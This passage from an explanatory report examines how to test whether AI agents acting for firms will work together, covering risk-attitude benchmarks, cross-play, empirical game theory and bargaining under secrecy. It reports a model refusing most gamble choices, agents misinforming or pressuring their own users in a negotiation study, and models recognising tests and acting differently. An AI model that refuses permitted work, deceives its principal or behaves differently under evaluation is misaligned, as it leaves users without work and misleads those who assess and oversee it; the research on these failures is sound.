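| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| **GLM-5.2** | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| **Kimi K3** | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 appear to have nearly the same risk attitude when tested only on their own behalf. When acting for humans, however, GPT-5.6 Sol would gamble rather than take a sure offer of 9, while Kimi K3 would usually take the offer. They would probably also differ at 8, but this prediction is less certain because the 95% interval for Kimi K3's certainty equivalent runs from 7.36 to 8.15. When the prompt added that each token was worth $10 to the person, Kimi K3's certainty equivalent rose to about 8.2, so both models would probably gamble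 rather than take a sure offer of 8.

Suppose two firms must jointly choose between a settlement worth 9 to each and a venture that pays each of them 20 or nothing with equal probability. The agent on Kimi K3 would favour the settlement by 1.24, while a risk-neutral agent on GPT-5.6 Sol would favour the venture by 1. A payment of 1.1 from the first firm to the second would make the settlement better for both. But if Kimi K3's true certainty equivalent is near the top of its interval, it gains only about 0.85 from settling, so making the payment would leave it worse off than choosing the venture. We can predict the disagreement if we know which agent is more cautious, but we need a more precise measurement to predict whether they can resolve it.

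The money condition shifted other models in the opposite direction. Gemini 3.8 Flash's certainty equivalent for a human fell by 0.67, to about 8.4, so, like Kimi K3, it would take a sure 9. GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent didn't change. An assessor therefore has to describe the principal and the stakes as they will be in deployment, since leaving out either can change which agents appear to match.

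### Larger stakes

A firm might try out an agent on small purchases before trusting it with large ones. To test whether choices at small stakes predict choices at large ones, Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles with average payoffs ranging from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average.

Claude Sonnet 5's risk premium grew from about 10% of the average payoff at stakes of $10 to about 24% at $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from about 5% to about 15%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from roughly zero to about 8%. Two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout.

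Suppose agents on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can each choose between a gamble and a guaranteed payment worth 80% of the gamble's average payout. If the average payout is $10, both would gamble rather than take $8. If it is $10 million, the agent on Sonnet 5 would take the guaranteed $8 million, while the agent on GPT-5.6 Sol would still gamble. A trial that used only small sums would not reveal this difference.

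The result also shows why an assessor can't record a model's risk tolerance as one dollar figure. With the exponential utility function from the carrier example, Sonnet 5's choices imply a tolerance of about $12 at stakes of $10 and about $4.4 million at stakes of $10 million. Its tolerance also didn't grow in proportion to the stakes, because its premium would then have stayed at 10%. It is safest to measure risk tolerance at the stakes the agent will handle.

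### Changes in the prompt

An agent's risk attitude is hard to use in a compatibility test if it changes with the wording of the question. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore varied details that shouldn't matter. They rewrote the token game in 37 ways, including in legal language and as a drill sergeant would say it. Another 31 versions added a sentence, such as a claim that most people take the sure amount, a warning that a financial adviser would review the answer, or a fact about the Atlantic Ocean. They also changed the order of the options, the format of the answer, and whether the model saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time.

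Whether the offers were shown together barely affected the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it changed Claude Opus 5's by up to 1.46 tokens. That is more than the difference between Claude's choices for itself and for a human. Two assessors who tested the same model with different layouts could therefore report an incompatibility that came entirely from the layouts.

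Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5 as the more stable model, but their scores indicate the opposite. The score for repeated runs is a standard deviation, and the scores for changes of wording and format are the largest differences between certainty equivalents, so lower scores mean steadier behaviour. Opus 5 was the least steady of the four models on repeated runs, scoring 0.312 while the other three scored 0.034 or less.

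The near-zero scores of the others could hide a few phrases with large effects, because for the rewritten prompts and added sentences, the researchers counted only the 80% of results that varied least. That is sensible for describing ordinary behaviour, but a trading partner's agent that could try many phrases might find the ones with large effects.

Some prompts also make behaviour steadier. When the bad outcome in a realistic scenario was only a low number, such as less revenue or fewer trips, models that had been cautious often changed their answers with the wording. Their certainty equivalents moved by 0.15 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the same low number triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, the certainty equivalents moved by only 0.01 to 0.06. These figures are suggestive at most, because they come from three scenarios of each type. A principal who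 wants a predictable agent might do better to tell it the consequences of a bad outcome, such as a part arriving late, than to tell it to be careful.

An agent may also decline to choose. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused every choice about its own tokens and 69% of choices about a human's. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when the prompt described the sure option first. Mikaelson and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis, but an assessor would have to include it, because a purchasing agent that refuses at the wrong moment leaves the production line idle, whatever its risk attitude.

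### Caution or a different objective?

The certainty-equivalent method assumes that the model prefers more of whatever it is offered. This assumption is plausible for tokens, but much less plausible in some of the benchmark's thirteen realistic scenarios.

In one test, a model chooses between two oversight systems. The first lets it make a fixed number of decisions in every 100 without human review. The second gives it an even chance of 80 such decisions or 10. Claude Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 over this gamble, which averages 45. If it wanted as many independent decisions as possible, that choice would imply extreme risk aversion. But in its written explanation, it denied valuing independent decisions for their own sake and argued that oversight catches its errors. An agent that preferred fewer independent decisions would choose 14 even if it were risk-neutral.

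Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such explanations don't always match the causes of a model's behaviour. A choice between a guaranteed 14 and a guaranteed 45 would be better evidence. If the model still took 14, its objective alone would explain the choice, since neither option involves risk.

Money raises a milder form of the same problem. In another scenario, the model manages a pension fund for teachers and chooses between a steady annual return and an even chance of 12% or 2%. This was the one scenario in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk-averse. In one reply, Opus 5 noted that the gamble had the higher average return but chose a certain 6%, because a shortfall would hurt pensioners more than a surplus would help them. By that reasoning, each extra dollar is worth less the more the fund has. A model could instead value every dollar equally but dislike uncertainty,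 and its choice would look the same. Mikaelson and colleagues didn't try to separate these two explanations.

The distinction may not matter for predicting whether two agents will agree on this fund, but it matters when circumstances change. If the fund acquired a large reserve, a model that avoids risk to prevent shortfalls should become more willing to gamble, while one that avoids uncertainty for its own sake might not.

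### Separating perceived danger from willingness to accept it

Two agents may also choose differently because they see different amounts of danger. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate how much danger an agent sees from how much it is willing to accept. The study gave six language models and 100 people three simulated tasks: flying a drone through drifting wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs treatment, and dividing money among three assets.

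In the medical task, a participant watches a patient's vital signs change, rates the danger from 0 to 100, and assigns an urgency level from 1 (immediate) to 5 (non-urgent). Suppose two agents both rate a patient at 70, but one assigns level 2 and the other level 3. They perceive the same danger, but the second accepts more of it. If they instead rate the patient at 70 and 40, they might assign different levels entirely because they perceive the danger differently. Sharing information could reconcile agents that perceive different dangers, but not agents that already agree about the danger.

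Sun and colleagues sorted the decisions in each task into five categories, from most cautious to most aggressive. For each participant, they fitted a statistical model that predicts the category from the participant's own danger rating. If x is the rating divided by 100 and E(x) is the average category the model predicts, their score for risk attitude is

∫₀¹ E(x) dx.

The score is the average category across all levels of perceived danger, so it runs from 1 to 5, and lower scores mean more caution. They then ranked the six models in each task, with 1 as the most cautious. The medical and investment tasks gave the same ranking.

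| Model | Medical and investment | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4** | 1 | 6 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 2 | 1 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 3 | 2 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 4 | 3 |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 5 | 4 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 6 | 5 |

Without Grok 4, the other five models have the same order in all three tasks. When Grok 4 is included, the drone ranking has a correlation of only 0.33 with each of the other two. Excluding a model after seeing the results usually weakens a finding, but this agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the rankings were random, the chance that any five of the six models would have the same order in all three tasks would be at most 1 in 2,400. The exclusion is more worrying for an assessor, who may be dealing with an agent that runs on Grok 4. That model's caution with patients and money would have been a poor predictor of how it flies a drone.

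The drone task also separates perception of risk from acceptance of it less clearly. Participants rated the danger after the flight, with a record of their collisions in front of them, so a reckless pilot might call the environment dangerous because of its own crashes. The ratings also varied widely under identical conditions, by about 52% of their average for Qwen3-Max and about 24% for Grok 4.

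Sun and colleagues use "risk attitude" more broadly than decision theory does. The medical task penalises treating a sick patient too late more heavily than treating a healthy one too early. A risk-neutral agent that took this penalty seriously would assign urgent levels freely and so receive a cautious score. The score reflects how much perceived danger an agent will accept, whatever its reason.

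A stable ranking is also little evidence of whether two particular agents will agree, because that depends on where each one switches. Other rankings are less stable. In Mikaelson and colleagues' token game, Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than Claude Sonnet 5, both for itself and for a human. In their dollar gambles, Sonnet 5 was more cautious. The tests used different prompts and different units, so the reversal has more than one possible cause.

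The people in Sun and colleagues' study ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the models clustered in a narrow band. Many principals would therefore get an agent whose risk attitude differs from theirs, and agents on different models may agree with one another more often than their principals would. A later section considers how this similarity can itself cause harm.

### Whose risk attitude should an agent have?

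Most people are risk-averse in experiments. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) cites a well-known set of lottery experiments in which 56–81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, and only 13–29% were risk-neutral. A risk-neutral agent would therefore often take gambles that its principal would refuse. Whether this is a fault depends on the agent's purpose.

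Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two ways of designing an agent. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's risk attitude as closely as possible. An off-the-shelf tool pursues good results for the user, using a risk attitude that its developer has set or narrowly limited.

The case for copying a user's risk attitude is strongest when an agent speaks in the user's name. If an assistant arranges meetings and sends messages on someone's behalf, others will take its decisions as that person's own. Copying also makes sense if people care about risk for its own sake. Suppose a cautious saver's adviser secretly bets the saver's entire pension and wins. The saver has lost nothing if risk attitudes are only strategies for getting money. But if the saver also values not having the pension put at risk, the bet was bad for them even though it paid off, and overriding their caution would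 be paternalistic.

One reason for a common standard is that people's risk attitudes can work against their own goals. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce an investment firm's illustration of how $10,000 would have grown between 1970 and 2014. A conservative portfolio would have reached about $390,000, with a worst loss of 14%, and an aggressive one about $892,000, with a worst loss of 44%. A saver who is cautious about every investment may end up with too little to retire on. If the saver is also cautious about retirement, an agent can't follow both attitudes and has to choose between them.

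Some risk attitudes also endanger other people. A self-driving car shouldn't copy a passenger who likes to drive 30 miles per hour over the limit. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers can share responsibility for what such an agent does, so they have their own reasons to restrict it. Sometimes the principal's attitude is unknown. Buchak, whose theory of risk appeared in the discussion of the stag hunt, argues that someone who decides for others without knowing their risk attitudes should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable.

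A developer can choose an intermediate design, such as letting an agent copy its user within limits, starting from a default that adjusts partway toward the user, or offering a menu of fixed profiles. An agent might also be more cautious with large sums than with restaurant bookings.

Clatterbuck and colleagues examine the relationship between an agent, its user, its developer and society, but not what happens when two users' agents meet. If those agents copy their users' attitudes to risk, they will bring the users' disagreements about risk into every negotiation. A shared standard avoids those disagreements, but the agents may then agree on the worse outcome, as two equally cautious agents did in the stag hunt, and this could become the usual result if the shared standard is a cautious one.

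A menu of profiles makes it practical for assessors to test every pairing in advance. Five profiles, for example, give only fifteen pairings, including those of a profile with itself. Assessors can't do this if every agent copies its own user, because each pair is new.

When an agent acts for a company, copying the principal's risk attitude also requires deciding whose attitude to copy, since executives may be more cautious than shareholders would like. The principal's risk attitude is no easier to measure than the agent's, because estimates of people's risk attitudes vary with the method and the context. An assessor comparing the two should at least give both the same test.

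### From lotteries to deployment

All of Mikaelson and colleagues' gambles have even odds, while many commercial risks are lopsided. The cheaper carrier in the earlier example had a 5% chance of delivering late. Even-odds tests can't show how an agent treats such chances, because different theories of its caution fit the same result. For example, a certainty equivalent of 7.76 for an even chance of 20 tokens fits an agent with exponential utility and a risk tolerance of about 22 tokens. It also fits an agent that follows Buchak's theory and gives a probability p the weight p^1.37. The first agent would value a 5% chance of 20 tokens at about 0.7 tokens and the second at about 0.3, so if offered half a token instead, the first would keep the gamble and the second would take the half token, even though the benchmark scored them as identical.

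Mikaelson and colleagues recommend further tests with other odds, especially small chances of extreme results. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that choices between lotteries predict what a model does as an agent. A lottery question gives the model the probabilities and two labelled options to choose between. A purchasing agent has to notice that a carrier might be late, estimate the chance, and decide whether to look for another carrier, and it may never describe this as a gamble. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then act differently.

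An assessor could check whether the agent's lottery answers predict its choice of carrier by simulating a full purchase in which the agent has to work out the risk of lateness from the carrier's delivery records. If the agent chose the dependable carrier at about the price difference its lottery answers implied, the assessor would have some reason to trust the lottery test for that task. If it didn't, the simulated purchases would still provide useful evidence.

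## What does testing agents together show?

A simulated purchase can show how the factory's agent deals with an unreliable carrier. But an assessor has to run the factory's and supplier's agents together to see what happens when the supplier's agent turns down the factory's first three offers, because that depends on both agents.

### Building a joint test

The assessor first sets the conditions of the test. For the delivery, these are how many offers the agents can exchange, what each knows about the other's costs, and what happens if they don't agree. These conditions can determine the result. For example, two agents that always agree within ten rounds may look incompatible if the test stops after two.

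The assessor then chooses the partners. Pairing an agent with a copy of itself is easiest, but a deployed purchasing agent will often meet agents that other firms built. Cross-play therefore uses unfamiliar partners, and the results can depend heavily on which ones. *When Agents Lie* (2026) mixed a minority of agents running one model with a majority running another. In one of its games, the diner's dilemma, people split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Claude agents among GPT agents averaged 2.00, the same as their partners. Among Llama agents, they averaged between 4.33 and 5.99 across three versions of the test, while the Llama agents averaged less than 2.

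Testing agents only with their own kind can hide such differences. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, studied a trading game with 216 people, two language models from 2024 and a purpose-built statistical agent. In the medium-difficulty version, people achieved 59% of the best possible gain and language models up to 62%. But the language models made generous offers that their partners usually accepted, while people made offers closer to an even split and were rejected more often. The statistical agents demanded much more and were often rejected, but still gained the most. Each group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment didn't measure how much a generous language model would keep against a demanding statistical agent.

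Researchers built cross-play tests, which place agents among unfamiliar partners, before language-model agents were in commercial use. Google DeepMind's Melting Pot (2021) tested trained game-playing agents this way, and the Concordia contest (2024) did the same with language-model agents in written scenarios.

During the runs, the assessor records what each principal ends up with and any harm to outsiders. A combined total would not show whether each party reached the minimum set by the working definition.

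### Finding equilibria in the results

Suppose the factory and the supplier can each deploy a tough or a flexible agent. An assessor runs each of the four pairings several hundred times and averages each side's gains. The figures below are invented and list the factory's gain first. Two tough agents do badly because they close only 40% of their deals.

| | Supplier deploys tough agent | Supplier deploys flexible agent |
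|---|---|---|
| **Factory deploys tough agent** | $1,400 / $1,400 | $4,500 / $1,800 |
| **Factory deploys flexible agent** | $1,800 / $4,500 | $3,430 / $3,430 |

The flexible pair has the highest total, and no other pair gives both firms at least $2,000. But an assessor who approved it would be approving an arrangement that is not an equilibrium, because either firm could gain another $1,070 by switching to its tough agent. Once one firm has switched, the other does best to keep its flexible agent and accept $1,800.

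This method is called empirical game-theoretic analysis. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys its use in situations too complicated for researchers to write down the payoffs directly, so they get them from simulations instead. Each strategy can be a whole program. In the Trading Agent Competition, for example, research groups independently built agents that competed in simulated markets. This kind of analysis helped explain why the 2003 supply-chain tournament was prone to bouts of ruinous price cutting.

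One of the survey's examples shows how easily a verdict can change. Three bidders compete in three successive auctions, and the winner of each pays its own bid. Each bidder bids a fixed fraction of the value the next item would add to its holdings. The researchers simulated every combination of three fractions 10,000 times. The table gives one bidder's average gain when the other two use the same fraction.

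| Bidder's own fraction | Others bid 0.3 | Others bid 0.5 | Others bid 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 51.5 | 36.9 | 28.0 |
| **0.5** | 44.2 | 36.8 | 29.9 |
| **0.7** | 28.9 | 25.6 | 22.0 |

If all three bid 0.3, each gains 51.5 and would lose by switching, so this is an equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues find no other equilibrium. But if all three bid 0.5, each gains 36.8 and would gain only 0.1 more by switching to 0.3. If single results had a standard deviation of 30, an average over 10,000 of them would have a standard error of 0.3, and a difference of 0.1 could easily be noise. The distinction between the two outcomes matters to the bidders, who gain more when everyone bids 0.3, and to the seller, who is not in the table and earns least in that case.

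An equilibrium in such a table holds only among the strategies tested. A bid of 0.4 against two bidders at 0.3 earned about 50.5, still less than 51.5. A bid of 0.2 might do better, and the table can't rule that out. Similarly, a third version of the supplier's agent could overturn the analysis of the delivery.

Three bidders who each choose among three strategies can combine them in 27 ways, but only ten are distinct because the bidders are interchangeable. Testing three of those ten is enough to confirm that bidding 0.3 is an equilibrium (the one where everyone bids 0.3, and the two where one bidder switches to another strategy). A factory and its supplier are not interchangeable, so testing them takes more runs. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), which applies the method to pricing agents, uses one set of strategies for both firms when their costs and products are alike, and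 a separate set for each firm when they differ.

Researchers have also built payoff tables in which each strategy is a choice of language model. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) uses 80,100 simulated games to estimate payoffs for pairs of 13 models, all now several generations old. *CoopEval* (2026) also treats a principal's choice of model as a move in a game. This approach is useful for thinking about compatibility because a principal can replace an agent after an assessor has approved it.

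### Bargaining over road space

Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, had two language-model agents divide a road, one acting for all the autonomous vehicles and the other for all the human-driven ones. In each round, both agents claimed a share, and they reached a deal if their claims totaled no more than the whole road. Each round of delay reduced the value of a deal by 10%. If five rounds passed without a deal, each side received a share in proportion to its traffic, worth about 66% of its first-round value.

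The researchers told each agent either to win as much road as possible or to consider both sides' needs. They ran 1,080 trials with 45 mixes of traffic, and in half of the trials the prompt included background knowledge about traffic. The agents reached a deal in 69.4% of trials. The next table shows the rate for each pair of instructions, combining trials with and without the background knowledge.

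| | Human-driven side aggressive | Human-driven side fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous side aggressive** | 31% | 63% |
| **Autonomous side fair** | 85% | 99.6% |

Having one fair agent helped much more when that agent represented the autonomous vehicles. Both pairings with one fair agent use the same two instructions, so an assessor who only scored each instruction for fairness would have predicted the same rate for both.

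A deal can leave one side worse off than no deal. With equal traffic, a breakdown leaves each side with the equivalent of 33% of the road in the first round, so a side that settled immediately for 25% would do worse than if the talks had failed.

Changes in the agents' claims were a better guide to the outcome than the agents' tone. When one agent pressed the other to give way, the other pressed back about as often in successful negotiations (43% of the time) as in failed ones (42%). But it lowered its own claim 52% of the time in successful negotiations and raised it 67% of the time in failed ones.

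One small model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, played both sides, so this was not a test of cross-play. The same model also classified the tone of the messages. Each agent represented a population of vehicles, so the results are weak evidence about how two individual cars would settle who goes first at a junction.

### Deals that favour one side

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the available gain an agent obtains. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, 13 language models each completed 1,800 price negotiations with a simulated partner whose limits were hidden. In two thirds of the negotiations, some price would have benefited both sides, and every model except the old GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in at least 95% of them. In the remaining third, no price suited both sides, and the models almost never made a deal.

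Agents with these high deal rates obtained very different shares of the available gain. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the feasible deals but obtained 52% of the available gain, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and obtained 69%. A simple rule that gave up 30% of its remaining room with every offer also closed 99.9% but obtained 39%. An assessor who recorded only whether the agents reached a deal would have rated all three nearly perfect.

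The simulated partner follows the same rules with every model, so differences in the scores come from the models being tested. If the partner had been another language model, either one could have caused a bad result. But this design can't show how two real agents would fare together. When two agents bargain over a price, anything one gains from a better price comes from the other. Opus 4.6 obtained about 70% of the gain in the deals it closed and GLM-5.1 about 72%, so they couldn't both repeat those scores against each other.

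The partner's way of speaking also affected the results. All 13 models averaged lower, by up to 6 percentage points, when the partner's messages contained informative hints about its stance, although for four of them the difference could be due to chance. A real partner with a different style might produce different results.

### Unequal agents in one market

Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the staff market described at the start, did pair different models. Agents traded the same employees' belongings in four parallel markets. In two, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets were carried out, and participants didn't know which market that was until the end.

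Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. An Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent did, when the median price was $12. If the two effects are additive, they almost cancel when both sides use the same model, but the same item would sell for about $5.13 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus. A test that paired each model only with itself would miss this difference. The estimates cover only completed sales, so they may overstate Opus's advantage if it was better at finding promising deals.

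Asking the participants would not have revealed the problem. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. An assessor should therefore compare outcomes with limits the principals set beforehand, rather than rely on whether the principals feel satisfied afterwards.

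In Anthropic's market, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, or on prices after adjusting for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. In the driving study, instructions raised the agreement rate from 31% to nearly 100%. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent in Anthropic's market could look for another buyer, while each driving agent had only one partner. An assessor who has seen an instruction work in one setting still needs to test it in another.

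### When the user is present

Most joint tests give an agent a written description of what its principal wants and no further guidance. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared negotiations run this way with ones in which a simulated user answered one agent's questions and had to approve the deal. The study ran 11,200 negotiations with seven games and eight models.

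An agent with a user earned 13.7% more on average than one without. It made smaller concessions and presented a flexible preference to the other side as a fixed limit in 17% of negotiations, compared with 3%. The extra earnings did not always benefit both parties. In a game of dividing $100, the agent with a user earned about 26% more, which leaves less for its partner unless more negotiations end in a deal.

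The share of agents that misinformed the other side, pressured it without justification or brought in terms outside the negotiation also rose, from 2.6% to 5.5%. In 14.3% of negotiations, an agent misinformed or pressured its own user, for example by falsely claiming that the seller had refused to lower a price. This rate ranged from 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Such behaviour had almost no correlation with earnings, so it would not show up in a table of payoffs.

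When the user replied only with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you", the extra earnings disappeared, but the agent still misinformed or pressured its user in 8.6% of negotiations. The extra earnings therefore seem to depend on what the user tells the agent, while much of the misconduct occurs even when the user says almost nothing.

These rates may not carry over to real people, because GPT-5.6 Terra played every user and another OpenAI model judged the transcripts. The two agents in each negotiation also ran on the same model. Even so, if the factory's manager will approve each delivery fee, a test should include someone who plays the manager.

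### Scenarios or component properties

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, argues that simple games with language models are a poor guide to how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Researchers can easily classify the results of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. But these games leave out most of what matters in practice. More complicated scenarios are harder to interpret, because an agent may fail at them through poor reasoning rather than unwillingness to cooperate.

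Tilli also points out that irrelevant details can change how a model plays. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), for example, tested older models on a Prisoner's Dilemma in several languages and multiplied all the penalties by 10 or 0.1, which doesn't change which move is best. GPT-4o became more selfish as the penalties shrank, while Mistral Large defected more as they grew. With the smallest penalties and instructions in Vietnamese, Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently misunderstood the numbers and tried to maximize its penalty, an error that someone counting only cooperative moves would have mistaken for a preference.

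Such mistakes can be falsely reassuring. If two agents cooperate only because neither has worked out how to exploit the other, their cooperation may end when one of them gets a better model. The games also appear in textbooks and probably in training data, so a model may be repeating a familiar answer.

Tilli proposes measuring the properties that make agents cooperate or fail to, and studying separately how each property affects what happens when agents interact. Her list, from a 2025 workshop, has 27 properties in five groups.

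| Group | Properties |
|---|---|
| **Motivation** | Whose interests the agent serves, altruism, dislike of others' gains, impartiality between partners, how it discounts future rewards |
| **Modelling itself and others** | Predicting others' responses, judging whom to trust, knowledge of itself, assumptions about unfamiliar agents |
| **Communication and commitments** | Handling of private information, credibility, keeping commitments, persuasiveness, use of threats, deception |
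| **Norms** | Concern for reputation, understanding norms, following them, punishing those who break them, setting up institutions |
| **Strategy** | Pursuit of goals, consistency, rational choice, finding equilibria, looking for changes that harm nobody, choosing allies, resistance to exploitation |

An assessor can test one property in many different tasks, which makes it easier to separate the property from the wording of any one task. Some of these tasks may also be harder for an agent to recognise as tests. As the number of agents increases, the work grows more slowly than it would if the assessor tested every pair. Twenty agents need twenty profiles, and the assessor can compare any two profiles without running those agents together.

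The comparison works only if someone knows how the properties combine. The driving agents' instructions, for example, had different effects depending on which side received them. Tilli acknowledges that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another, and that omitting or poorly defining an important property could undermine earlier results. The list, which she does not present as complete, omits risk attitude, even though risk attitude is important in the stag hunt.

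She therefore still sees a use for scenarios in testing predictions. An assessor might measure two agents' stag-hunt thresholds at 0.5 and 0.71, as in the earlier example. The theory then predicts that the agents will fail to coordinate if each thinks its partner has a 0.6 chance of cooperating, and succeed if each thinks the chance is 0.8. If they also fail at 0.8, the assessor has missed something about the agents.

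Her criticism applies most strongly to a Prisoner's Dilemma used to represent commerce in general. It applies less to a detailed simulation of one factory ordering from one supplier that uses the two firms' actual software and order history. If the simulated agents often leave the production line idle, the firms have good reason to delay deployment even if nobody can explain the failures. But they will need an explanation to know whether the same agents can also negotiate a two-year contract.

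### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the two agents complete 300 simulated deliveries without a failure. If their true failure rate were f, the chance of such a record would be

(1 − f)³⁰⁰,

which falls to 5% when f is about 1%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore shows only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A useful rule is that a clean record of n runs puts the limit at about 3/n, so to get it down to 0.1%, the assessor needs about 3,000 clean runs. The driving study had three trials for each combination of traffic, instructions and knowledge. Three deals out of three are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%.

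The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If an assessor repeats ten scenarios 30 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the agents succeed, the 300 runs count as only ten independent ones. Seeing no failures then rules out only failure rates above about 26%.

More agents make the task much larger. Twenty agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. At 300 runs each, the pairs need 57,000 runs and the groups of three another 342,000. With so many pairs, some will also pass by luck. If every pair had a true failure rate of 1%, about nine of the 190 would still complete 300 runs without a failure, on average.

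A model update can make these results obsolete, as it can with the token gambles. Updating one of the twenty agents affects 19 pairs and 171 groups of three. If the owners update all twenty once a quarter, one at a time, and the assessor retests the affected pairs after each update, the pairs alone require 114,000 runs a quarter.

Larger samples don't help if the agents behave differently because they recognise the test. Tilli cites several studies of this problem, including *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* by Kovarik and colleagues (2025). Suppose a pair never fails when either agent recognises the test, which happens in half the runs. After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate in real use is about 2%, not 1%. If an agent recognises the test in 95% of runs, the bound is about 20%, and if it does so in every run, the runs give no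 upper bound at all. Assessors rarely know how often the agents recognise a test.

Reid and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence and testing in stages that gradually increase the potential for harm. They write for a single organisation that controls all its agents, but two firms could agree to test this way. The factory's and supplier's agents might first negotiate real orders while human buyers make the decisions, then close deals under $500 by themselves. Real orders would give the agents fewer clues that someone is testing them, and the $500 cap would limit the cost of any one mistake.

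## What if owners conceal their agents' objectives or limits?

The assessments described so far need information that firms may want to keep from each other. In the delivery example, the part is worth $8,000 to the factory and costs the supplier $1,000. A supplier that knew the $8,000 figure could hold out for a fee of $7,900, and one that knew about the Friday deadline could wait. A supplier that knew the factory was risk-averse could also expect it to give way sooner, as in the earlier example of dividing 100. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) models this kind of fear. In the model, once the party that sets the terms learns the other's true position, it leaves the other with no more than it would get by walking away.

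Owners may also misstate their position. Suppose each firm needs to gain only $1,000 from the delivery but tells the assessor that it needs $4,000, because a higher agreed minimum would protect its share. The delivery would gain the two firms $7,000 in total, so the assessor concludes that no fee can satisfy both and rejects a pair of agents that might have done well.

### Deals that secrecy prevents

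Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure fully overcomes this problem under fairly ordinary conditions. In their model, a buyer and a seller each know what an item is worth to them, but know only the range and probabilities of the other's value. The two values are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worthwhile. Both parties are risk-neutral, either can stay out if it expects to lose, and no outsider subsidises the trade. No rules can then ensure that self-interested parties trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

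The proof first replaces the bargaining rules, whatever they are, with a procedure that gives the same results, in which both parties confidentially report their values to a coordinator and neither gains by lying. To keep the parties honest, this procedure has to give a high-value buyer at least as much as it could get by posing as a low-value buyer, and a low-cost seller at least as much as it could get by posing as a high-cost seller. If the parties trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, these rewards add up to more than the trade produces.

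Myerson and Satterthwaite illustrate the size of the loss with a procedure that Chatterjee and Samuelson had studied. Suppose the factory's value and the supplier's cost are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $10,000. Both agents name a price at the same time. If the factory's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise, they don't trade.

If the supplier's agent always named its true cost, a factory's agent with a value of $8,000 would gain $1,600 on average by naming $8,000, but about $2,133 by naming $5,333. The lower figure loses some deals but improves the price of the rest. The supplier's agent has a similar reason to overstate its cost. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, the two agents name

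factory's price = ⅔ × value + $833

supplier's price = ⅔ × cost + $2,500.

They therefore trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least $2,500, a quarter of the range. With the original figures of $8,000 and $1,000, they name $6,167 and $3,167 and settle on about $4,667. With a value of $6,000 and a cost of $4,000, they name $4,833 and $5,167, so the firms lose a deal worth $2,000.

About 56% of worthwhile deals go through. The deals that fail are the smaller ones, so the firms still realise about 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure does better on average in this example, so more competent agents wouldn't recover the other 16%. The firms would do much worse under a profit-maximising broker who controlled the market. The broker would allow a trade only if the gap were at least $5,000. This would realise half of the possible gains, and the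 broker would keep half of that.

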